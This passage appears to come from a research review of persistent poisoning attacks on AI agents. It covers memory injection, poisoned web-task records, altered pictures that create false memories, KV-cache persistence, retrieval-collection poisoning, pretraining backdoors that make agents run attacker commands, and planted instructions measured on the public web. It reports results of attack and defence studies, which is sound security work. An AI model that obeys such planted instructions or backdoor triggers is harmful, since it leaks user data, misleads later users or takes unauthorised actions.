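Huang and colleagues tested whether harmless work weakens a saved rule. They ran the agents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gave each one up to five ordinary documents between the attack and the later task. They found no consistent decline in the success rate as the number of documents increased. But all eight combinations of agent and task had a lower success rate after five documents than at the start, and the average fell from 80 to 67 per cent. Some of the declines are very small, and each combination appears to have had only 30 trials. Others are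 large, such as the fall from 86.7 to 50.0 per cent for forms on Claude Code.

Wang and colleagues also measured a gradual decline in how often Claude Code followed the planted instruction. After four unrelated sessions, the rate fell from 35 to 30 per cent of all cases with GPT-5 and from 25 to 20 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A large amount of earlier material made more difference. Yang and colleagues put about 48 harmless conversations into each memory system before the attack, then gave the agent tasks from several fields. The agent acted on the planted text in 0 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Every memory system had a higher rate in the same kind of test without the earlier conversations. Letta's rate was around 15 per cent without them and zero with them.

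Experiments that begin with an empty memory may exaggerate the risk to someone who has used an agent for months. But a low rate per task can add up over many tasks. With Memora, the agent acted on the planted text in 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but at least once in 45 per cent of the task sequences.

### Pages that a web agent visits

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reproducing the path from a web page to a later action. The attacker can add text to a website as any member of the public could, in a product description or forum post. The researchers ran copies of an online shop, a classified-ads site and a forum on their own computers.

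An agent first does a task on one site, where it sees the planted text. The system stores a complete record of the task, including the pages. Later, the agent receives this record as background for a related task on another site. For example, it might look at a guitar in an online shop and later search a forum for reviews of it. The attack succeeds if the agent then takes the action the attacker chose, such as opening a link that would post a favourable review.

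The highest attack success rates were 32.5 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 23.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 19.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 was better at ordinary tasks than the other models but was still vulnerable.

The headline figures are probably higher than a real attack would achieve, because the rates for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 come from tests in which the researchers made the websites malfunction, for instance by ignoring clicks or garbling text. Agents struggling with a site were more likely to follow the planted instruction. With working websites, GPT-5-mini's rate was at most 4.6 per cent.

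For the main results, the researchers also placed the poisoned page directly in the stored record. In a smaller set of tests with four of the six models, the agent browsed freely. It reached the poisoned page in 59 to 78 per cent of runs, and the whole attack succeeded in 0 to 13.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B again had the highest rate.

| Model | Agent saw the planted text | Attack succeeded, share of all runs |
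|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71–75% | 7.4–13.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61–76% | 2.5–4.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59–78% | 2.5–4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 67–70% | 0–2.8% |

The ranges cover different versions of the planted text. When Zou and colleagues counted only the runs in which the agent had seen the text, the results were close to those from the records they had prepared.

Even these tests leave out some steps of the attack. The tasks sent the agent to a particular site, so it didn't have to find the site through a search engine. The agent didn't search its memory either. The researchers matched related tasks by similarity and gave the agent the poisoned record directly. They argue that a real system would naturally retrieve the record, but Yang and colleagues found that retrieval can range from about a third to nine-tenths of later tasks, depending on the memory system. A system that summarises its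 records might also drop the planted text, a possibility Zou and colleagues did not test.

### Pictures that create false memories

The text in the experiments above was visible to anyone who looked closely. A picture can also mislead a model through pixel changes that a person can't see. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque used such pictures in July 2026 to alter what an agent remembered (*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*).

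The attacker changes only the picture and has no access to the agent's models, memory or text. The altered picture looks normal to the user, but the model describes or retrieves it as something else. For instance, a health assistant might record a healthy meal as a high-calorie one and later give unsuitable advice.

The researchers tested the attack on five memory systems, with GPT-4o as the main model. When the user's earlier messages had already described the subject of the picture, the attack succeeded in 61.6 per cent of tests on average. When the picture introduced a new subject, so the memory held nothing that could contradict it, the average was 58.4 per cent, ranging from 37.5 per cent for Mem0 to 81.3 per cent for NGMemory.

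The two averages measure different things. In the first situation, Bouzidi and colleagues counted a success when the agent's response resembled the content of the attacker's target picture. In the second, they counted a success when the agent repeated the false claim. The reported loss of correct answers in the first situation was much smaller than the average success rate, at about 17 per cent. Many questions had answers in the text of the conversation, so the agent could still answer them after retrieving a misleading picture.

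The second set of results also seems to come from only a few questions. Every success rate with GPT-4o is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each memory system was tested on 16 questions. If so, one different answer would change a system's rate by about six percentage points.

Other models were vulnerable too. On one memory system, the success rate for pictures about a new subject ranged from 48.8 per cent with GPT-4o-mini to 81.3 per cent with GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same rate as GPT-4o, 56.3 per cent.

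Bouzidi and colleagues say an agent could pick up an altered picture from a web page, a compromised image host, or malicious software on the user's device. They replaced pictures in existing conversations and then asked questions about them, without testing any of these routes. Their results support the claim that an altered picture can mislead a memory system after storage, but don't show how often an agent would save a picture it came across on a website.

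### Influence that remains in the KV cache

A note or a stored picture comes back into the model's input when the agent retrieves it. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (October 2026), Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues asked whether a picture could still influence a model that had lost access to it.

The KV states for later messages partly reflect pictures that came before them. Some systems save memory by removing a picture's own KV states while keeping those of the later text. Others replace a long conversation with a summary but keep the KV states that the model computed for the summary while the conversation was still in its context.

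Dobre and colleagues built on an earlier attack, Visual Memory Injection, in which a slightly altered picture stays in the conversation. The model behaves normally until the user asks a particular question, such as which stock to buy, and then gives the attacker's recommendation. When they prevented the model from using the picture at that point, this attack's success rate was 0 per cent. They then prepared new pictures designed to influence the KV states of later messages.

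The researchers had white-box access to the models. Most of the tests used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model, with 40 photographs and four recommendations. The attack succeeded in about 80 to 90 per cent of tests for a stock and a political party, and in 40 to 60 per cent for a car and a phone. On a second model, Gemma-4-12B, it succeeded in more than 90 per cent of conversations with up to three harmless exchanges before the final question, and in 73 per cent of those with six.

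In a test of much longer conversations, the effect could last for 100 exchanges, or about 40,000 tokens. With the more successful training method, 85 per cent of the photographs still produced the attacker's recommendation when the researchers made three altered versions of each photograph and kept the best one. The average across all three versions was 42 per cent.

The influence could also survive a summary. The attack succeeded in 89 per cent of conversations when the model could still see the picture while writing the summary, and in 70 per cent when it no longer could. These figures also use the best of three versions. The researchers counted a test as a failure if the recommendation's keywords appeared in the summary or an earlier reply, so a person checking those texts after a successful attack would not have found the keywords.

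#### The cache-swap test

Dobre and colleagues tested whether an altered picture's influence lay in the text of a conversation or in its KV states. They generated a conversation with the altered picture, then ran exactly the same text through the model with the original picture to produce a second set of KV states. They asked the question with each set in turn, while preventing the model from using either picture. They repeated the procedure with a conversation that the model had written after seeing the original picture.

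| Text written after seeing | KV states computed with | Success, pictures prepared for late removal | Success, pictures prepared for early removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered picture | Altered picture | 100% | 100% |
| Altered picture | Original picture | 0% | 0% |
| Original picture | Altered picture | 57% | 92% |
| Original picture | Original picture | 0% | 0% |

The table includes only cases in which the normal attack worked, so the first row is 100 per cent. "Late removal" means removal just before the final question, and "early removal" means removal after the first exchange.

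The attack never worked with KV states from the original picture, even when the text came from the attacked conversation. With KV states from the altered picture, it often worked on text the model had written without seeing that picture. This is strong evidence that the KV states carried the influence. A system could therefore remove the influence by recomputing the states from the remaining text, though this would take extra time and computing power.

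All of this happened within one conversation with one user. The researchers did not store the KV states for use in another session. They also did not test whether a picture prepared for one model works on another whose internals the attacker cannot see.

An ordinary shared prefix cache would carry an altered picture's influence to another user only if that user's conversation began with the same altered picture. HijackKV affected other users, but it needed a less strict cache and an attacker who submitted text directly.

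### From private to shared state

None of the researchers placed their test material on the public web. Their experiments start at different points in the process that would follow publication, and all stop before a second user makes a request.

| Study | How the agent received the content | What the system kept | Where the researchers looked for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The user handed over a document | A note, if the agent saved the rule | A new session for the same user |
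| Wang and colleagues | The task included a file or page | A note, if the agent saved the instruction | A new session for the same user |
| Yang and colleagues | A tool returned it | Notes or facts from the session | Later tasks with the same memory |
| Zou and colleagues | The agent browsed to the page, or the researchers put it in the record | A full record of the task | A later task for the same user |
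| Bouzidi and colleagues | The user shared a picture | The picture and related text | Later questions in the same user's history |
| Dobre and colleagues | The conversation included a picture | KV states of later text | Later in the same conversation |

The results for private memory partly apply to memory that a team shares. An agent's choice to save a planted rule probably doesn't depend much on who will read the note later. A colleague's agent that retrieves the note faces much the same decision as the first user's agent in a new session. But access rules may keep the note from the colleague, and a busy team's memory contains many competing notes. The drop that Yang and colleagues measured after filling the memory with harmless conversations suggests this competition could matter a great deal.

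We can learn much less from these experiments about semantic caches, which store answers, than about agent memory, which stores notes. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the agents usually answered the original question correctly while saving the malicious rule, so a semantic cache would usually have stored a correct answer. Zou and colleagues likewise designed their attack so that the first task would finish normally. A high rate of memory poisoning therefore can't be used to estimate how often a web page would poison a shared cache.

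For one attack goal, called cross-user propagation, Wang and colleagues checked whether the agent wrote the attacker's value into a document intended for somebody else. It did so in 70 per cent of the cases in which it had saved the instruction. The test didn't involve a second user's agent, so whether the recipient or the recipient's agent would have acted on the value remains untested.

Zou and colleagues didn't test shared memory, which they considered unrealistic because users typically have their own. They contrast their work with MINJA, an earlier attack that affected other users through shared memory. MINJA's attacker sent queries to the agent instead of publishing content for it to find. Shared document collections provide a more direct test, because one document can affect everyone whose requests retrieve it.

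## Experiments on shared document collections and training data

Retrieval collections and model weights usually keep web content much longer than a cache does. Researchers have tested both extensively, though they usually plant the poisoned text themselves.

### How a planted document reaches an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation answers questions from a document collection in three stages. During indexing, a program splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each one. During retrieval, it computes an embedding for the user's question and picks the passages with the most similar embeddings, often the top five. Many systems then use a second model, a reranker, to compare these passages with the question more closely and reorder them. During generation, the language model receives the question and the best passages and writes an answer.

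A planted document affects an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model relies on it. If a system retrieves a false document for 60 per cent of the questions on a topic, and the model relies on it in half of those cases, 30 per cent of the answers will be false.

Retrieval systems usually don't retrieve ordinary planted text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added malicious text to 11 standard collections, one of which had 8.8 million documents. Natural questions never retrieved the text unless the researchers had tuned it to match a particular question. Tuned text was retrieved almost every time with all eight embedding models they tried. The attacker has to choose the question in advance, but tuning cost as little as 21 US cents per question.

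Splitting a tuned document into passages and reranking them can still stop the attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a document's similarity to the question remained in its best passage. With the smallest passages they tested, three published attacks kept a median of 30 to 34 per cent, while a passage needed about 70 per cent to survive reranking. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed to withstand splitting kept 81 per cent, so splitting and reranking mainly stop attacks that were not designed this way.

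A model may too readily trust a false document it reads. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a single plausible false article at the top of the search results caused the accuracy of six leading models to fall sharply. The models had unlimited access to truthful sources but made little effort to search further. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that attacks could influence answers even when their documents weren't ranked highest.

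### Thirteen attacks on the same collections

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 published attacks under the same conditions. Seven were designed to make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker, and six to make it refuse to answer. The researchers used five public question sets, 100 target questions for each category of attack, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the main answering model.

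They then repeated the tests after adding a medium and a large number of documents with correct answers. The table shows how often two of the attacks produced the chosen false answer. PoisonedRAG is one of the best known, and CorruptRAG-AK held up best against the added documents.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG: original | Medium | Large | CorruptRAG-AK: original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
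| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

On average, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 76 to 6 per cent and CorruptRAG-AK's from 94 to 25 per cent. In the original Natural Questions collection, the system's top five passages usually included only one with the correct answer, which left room for planted ones. In the enlarged collections, correct passages filled more of the top five.

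The protection comes more from competing correct documents than from the size of the collection. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) reports that the standard Wikipedia collections for Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain 2.7 and 5.2 million passages. Nearly all of these passages are irrelevant to any given question. A false page about the capital of France would compete with thousands of correct pages, but one about a small museum's opening hours may compete only with the museum's own page.

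Zhang, Xin and colleagues also found that systems that retrieve images paired with text were vulnerable, partly because the images and texts in the collection matched only loosely. Agents that look up earlier problems and their solutions in a database were also highly vulnerable, and attacks written for document collections worked on them with few changes. The attacks were less effective in conversations with several turns, where the system rewrote each question before searching. They also did poorly against systems that skip retrieval when the model doesn't need it.

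In all these tests, the researchers added the false text to the collection themselves. They assume that an attacker could do the same by editing a source such as Wikipedia, but they didn't test whether the edit would last until the source was next indexed. The results therefore cover storage and reuse, but not publication or reading.

### A test with live web search

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) used live Google results, a setting closer to the open web. Deep-research agents run many searches and combine what they find into a report with citations. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or finding a restaurant. The same few pages, often Reddit threads, kept appearing for different questions on the same topic. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages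 the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post.

For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the page that came up most often among those where the public can post. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its short summary in the results to promote an invented product or business.

| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the invented item | Report named it when the page came up |
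|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 per cent of reports cited the planted text. The detailed results show that this range excludes runs in which the page never appeared. Across all runs, 22 to 37 per cent of reports named the invented item.

The planted words made up about a third of the altered summary. When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead, the planted text was at most 4 per cent of what they retrieved. Even so, when an altered page came up, 30 to 53 per cent of the reports named the item. Results varied greatly by topic. The altered page never came up for questions about weight-loss supplements, because few pages that the public can post on appeared repeatedly in those searches. In a later test with 460 questions based on posts in supplement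 forums, 10 per cent of reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov posted nothing online, so they didn't test whether moderators would delete such a comment or how soon Google would index it. They also couldn't attack commercial agents this way, but they did count the agents' citations. Sites where the public can post supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those in OpenAI's Deep Research.

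Each run searched the web afresh, so one user's run didn't pass stored answers to another's. Users would share only the altered page and the search engine's index. Another 2026 test used a stored collection of web pages. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Bi and colleagues combined 72,039 clean pages with 770 poisoned ones at each of three levels of attack. About 1 per cent of the pages were poisoned, a share that an attacker might achieve on a narrow topic but not across the web.

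### Poisoned memories with pictures

In *MemVenom* (June 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues attacked web agents whose memory contains both text and pictures. These agents look at a screenshot of the current page, retrieve related memories and choose an action. The researchers planted memories meant to stay inactive until the agent sees a page with a particular visual mark. The agent is then meant to retrieve them and pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's, for example by leaking private data or making an unauthorised payment.

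The researchers tested 48 combinations of three agent designs, four models and four harmful goals. The full attack's success rate averaged about 72 per cent across these combinations and ranged from 22.52 to 99.15 per cent. The lowest and highest rates both came from the same agent design running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with different goals. The agent retrieved the planted memory more than 90 per cent of the time in all but one combination, so most of the variation came from whether it then acted on the memory.

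Before the attack, the agents completed only 12 to 47 per cent of the users' tasks. These rates are all multiples of one-seventeenth, which suggests that the researchers measured them on only 17 tasks. Poisoning had no consistent effect on the completion rates.

MemVenom assumes that the attacker can insert entries into the agent's memory before anyone uses it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that such entries could come from web pages, shared memory collections or outside data suppliers, but they tested none of these routes. The 99.15 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often an agent would save a malicious page it found while browsing. The attacker must also get the visual mark onto a page that the agent visits later.

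### How crawled pages become model weights

A developer who trains a language model on web text starts with a crawl, a large set of pages that a program has downloaded. Other programs extract the text, discard spam, duplicates and unsuitable pages, and assemble the rest into a dataset. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

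In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues argued that it was practical for an outsider to poison training datasets. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts their estimate that about $60 could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images. Carlini and colleagues also considered poisoning through edits to Wikipedia. Later experiments generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, so the attacker would have to plant more documents as datasets grew.

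Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each dataset. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish.

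The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The near-constant number of poisoned documents also doesn't apply to every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how junk text in the training data affects a model's predictions on clean text, and found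 that sensitivity to the junk changed with model size and over the course of training.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious behaviour, in which an agent runs a program chosen by the attacker when a trigger appears. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them to act as agents that run commands on a computer. Only the pretraining data was poisoned.

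With 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned, the backdoor survived post-training. One trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. It succeeded for 13.1 per cent of test requests with the smallest model, 51.9 per cent with the middle one and 92.7 per cent with the largest. The other trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. It succeeded for only 10.5 per cent of test requests with the largest model.

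In these percentages, a request counts as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is appropriate because an attacker may need only one success among many users. But the measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is against any one person. If each attempt were independent and had an 8 per cent chance of success, the reported success rate would be about 93 per cent.

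The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005 per cent of their data, so 0.1 per cent is about 500,000 documents. In the single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked for 1.4 per cent of requests. They didn't test the ordinary trigger with that number of documents.

### What survives filtering

Both of these experiments put the poison directly into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poison would reach a training dataset if an attacker posted comments on other people's websites. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive widely used for training.

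Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 pages examined. The text extractor kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. An attacker could not use advertisements in this way because the crawler saved pages before their adverts loaded.

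Graf and colleagues regard 190,000 attempts as feasible with automated posting. However, the calculation combines two different kinds of poison. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words of readable text, while the 250 documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and included long stretches of gibberish. The result shows that comments can reach a training set, but not that 250 of them would create a backdoor.

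Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over another. When 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Post-training reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models generally retained less of the bias, whereas the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with model size. Ordinary post-training may correct a general preference more easily than a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, but the two studies also used different training data and measures of success.

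### Delay, reach and removal compared with caches

| | Caches of answers or pictures | Retrieval collection | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Measured: the next matching request can receive a planted result | Inferred: until the next indexing | Inferred: until a developer trains and releases a new model, often months |
| Filtering | Measured: competing genuine entries reduce success | Measured: splitting, reranking and correct documents reduce success | Simulated: planted comments reach the dataset on about 0.13% of pages |
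| People affected | Measured for one image cache: unwanted logos for up to about 0.2% of prompts | Inferred: everyone whose question retrieves the document | Inferred: potentially everyone who uses the model, though a backdoor also needs its trigger |
| Removal | Inferred: delete the entry or let it expire | Inferred: delete the document and update the index | Partly measured: further training weakens some effects and leaves others |

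The measured entries come from separate experiments with different content and models, so readers can't use them to rank the three kinds of storage by overall risk. The figures for reach are especially hard to compare because the image-cache study replayed real prompts, while the retrieval studies used questions that the planted document was meant to answer.

Removing a document from a collection is simple once somebody has found it, but a semantic cache may still hold answers based on it, so an administrator would have to clear those too.

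An administrator cannot delete a poisoned page from a model's weights, because the weights do not store it as a separate entry. The developer can train the model further, but in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the agent backdoors survived post-training on clean data. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned pages would remove their influence, but it is expensive, and the developer would first have to identify the pages.

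## Measurements of instructions planted on the public web

In nearly all the experiments above, researchers planted the text themselves, so the results don't show how often people plant instructions on real websites. Several groups have searched archives of the public web to find out. They found instructions for language models on thousands of pages, which is a tiny share of the web. Most of the instructions came from the sites' owners, and many were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away from the content.

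These searches can show only that instructions were published, because an archive doesn't record whether an agent read a page. Publication is the first of the four steps from a web page to an agent's later answer.

### How rare the instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025. A host is the part of a web address that names the site, so a blog with its own subdomain counts separately. They looked for wording known from earlier injections, checked the matches by hand, and were left with 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

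About one page in 124,000 therefore contained an instruction, and about one host in 87,000 had at least one such page. The affected hosts averaged 34 such pages each, so the whole count comes from a few hundred sites.

To collect more examples, Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. At least 1,757 of the hosts, or 86 per cent, came only from these searches. The larger collection is useful for studying what people write, but it can't show how common the practice is, because the extra searches targeted servers that send such text.

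Much of the planted text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions in the larger collection into 363 templates, or groups of nearly identical wordings. Of these, 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the instructions, and the most common one appears 3,504 times.

### Who writes them and why

In the larger collection, 78.4 per cent of the instructions were in a site's own content, 20.1 per cent were in content that a platform hosted for someone else, and 1.4 per cent came from users' interactions with a site. Comments on other people's pages, the route that Graf and colleagues simulated for training data, would presumably belong to the last group. Outsiders could use that route, but few seem to have done so.

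Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by purpose. The groups add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes.

| Purpose | What the text tries to make a model do | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Produce nonsense, run destructive commands or drop its restrictions | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content | Leave personal information or copyrighted work alone | 4,093 | 1,795 |
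| Detecting bots | Reveal that a program is reading the page | 3,096 | 245 |
| General override | Abandon its task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | Promote a product, cite a page, write a good review or favour a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal secrets or its own hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruptive instructions as offensive, a label that can mislead. Of the 8,894 disruptive instructions, 8,469 ask for corrupted or excessive output, and they mainly target programs that collect data from websites. A site owner who wants such programs to collect rubbish has much the same motive as one who forbids collection outright. Only 157 instructions contain commands that could damage a computer or database if an agent ran them.

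The reputation group makes up only a tenth of the collection, but it matters most for caches. If an agent obeys a request for nonsense, the first user will notice something is wrong, but a recommendation for a particular product looks like a normal answer, so nobody has a reason to remove it from a semantic cache before the next person asks. However, more than a third of this group, 542 instructions that demand a citation, came from two hosts.

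None of the groups is specific to caches or persistent memory. The people who wrote these texts mostly wanted to affect whatever program was reading the page at that moment. If an agent's altered answer then entered a shared cache, that would usually be a side effect.

Khodayari and colleagues also found that the instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and were concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services had higher rates than their popularity alone would suggest, while banking and air travel sites had lower rates.

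### Hidden text and how long it stays

About 70 per cent of the instructions in the larger collection are in data that browsers don't display. Just over half are in HTTP headers, short lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. Others are in comments in the page's code, in structured data for search engines, or in the descriptions that messaging apps use for link previews.

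Another 2,703 instructions were in the part of the page that browsers display, but the site hid them, for example by making the text the same colour as the background. Altogether, about 87 per cent of the instructions were invisible to human readers, and Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 as visible.

A site owner who writes text for machines has little reason to show it to human visitors, so hiding it doesn't prove bad intent. Hidden text also doesn't always reach a model. Headers and code comments reach it if the tool passes on the server's complete response, but not if the tool passes on only the page's readable text.

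To see how old the instructions were, Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1 per cent already had an instruction. The share was 77.3 per cent at six months and 65.8 per cent at twelve.

These figures probably overstate how long a new instruction will last. Monthly crawls are more likely to catch an instruction that stays up for a year than one that stays up for a week, so any single crawl contains mostly long-lived ones. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages in January 2026, roughly three months after the crawl, about 34 per cent of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone. They also checked by hand with a normal browser, because some sites might have shown their automated browser a different page.

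Even so, many instructions stay online longer than the cache entries that an agent might create from them. A short expiry time therefore limits how long each entry lasts but does not stop the false answer from returning. If a semantic cache deletes the answer after a day and the page is still online, the agent may read the page again when it gets a similar question, and the same answer can re-enter the cache.

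### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They randomly selected 100 differently worded instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials in total. The researchers read all the answers to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of doing its task.

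| Group | Models | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | LFM-2 2.6B, Qwen3.5 0.8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | Qwen3.5 9B, 27B and 35B, Step 3.5 Flash, Mistral Small 24B | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large | GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Proprietary | GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 mini | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The models followed the instruction most often when they received the page as plain text, in 3.9 per cent of trials. The rate was 1.1 per cent with either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2 per cent with the server's complete response. On plain text, small models followed the instruction in 8 per cent of trials, and the other groups in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent.

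Khodayari and colleagues think the code and the snapshot help because they preserve signs that text is hidden or out of place. In plain text, a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. Failed trials also account for part of the low rates. The models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3 per cent of trials with HTML and 25.8 per cent with complete responses, mostly because the input was too long. Excluding these trials raises the two rates only to about 1.4 and 0.3 per cent, so failures don't explain most of the gap.

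The 3.9 per cent rate for plain text may also understate how often an instruction in a page's ordinary text works. Converting a page to text normally removes code comments and never includes headers, so some of the 100 instructions may have been missing from the plain-text version.

In six trials, the model recognised the instruction and warned about it but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to the specified language.

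These results come from instructions that people had actually published, and the rates are far below those in most of the laboratory experiments, where researchers designed the text to succeed. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested. The test included only one model from OpenAI's commercial range, GPT-5.4, and none from Anthropic or Google's Gemini series.

A semantic cache could pass a corrupted summary on to later users, but the trials did not test this. They ended with the summary and involved no cache, tools or second user.

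The two main results imply that an agent opening pages at random from the crawl, and receiving them as plain text, would follow a planted instruction roughly once in every 3.2 million pages (124,000 divided by 0.039). Real agents choose pages from search results. They will probably encounter fewer instructions on questions that lead to well-known sites, but could encounter one every time on a question that someone has targeted by pushing a page up the search rankings.

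### Signs of growth

In April 2026, Google published the results of scanning versions of the same archive from different months. Its threat intelligence researchers searched the pages for common injection phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and finally reviewed the results by hand. The model's check was necessary because most of the matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as actual injections.

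Google's researchers sorted the remaining instructions into five broad categories. Some were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others were helpful guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include relevant context. A third category tried to make assistants promote a business, and at least one of these seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. A fourth tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The fifth category was malicious and contained attempts to steal data or delete a user's files.

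The malicious attempts were mostly crude. Google found few signs of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and many of the attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google published no counts, so the 32 per cent increase could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The comparison also covers only three months, and Common Crawl doesn't collect exactly the same pages each time. The increase is a reason to repeat the measurement, but it isn't enough to establish a lasting trend.

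The security company Forcepoint reported similar findings that month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that identical templates on several domains pointed to organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues saw similar repetition but concluded only that the practice was becoming routine. This weaker conclusion is safer, because people who copy a popular prank or an anti-scraping notice also produce identical text on unrelated sites.

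Later scans looked at places where websites openly address AI systems, such as llms.txt, a file that gives language models a short guide to a site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. A search for typical injection phrases flagged ten files. The researchers read all ten and found that four contained genuine injections, including a joke and a security researcher's clearly labelled test. The other six were false alarms, such as documentation that explained how language models work.

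The result depends heavily on what counts as an injection. Besides the four genuine cases, 102 files told models to favour the publisher's products or ignore competitors, and 3,793 contained mild steering, such as which pages to concentrate on. Such promotional text could bias an answer without using the wording that security filters look for.

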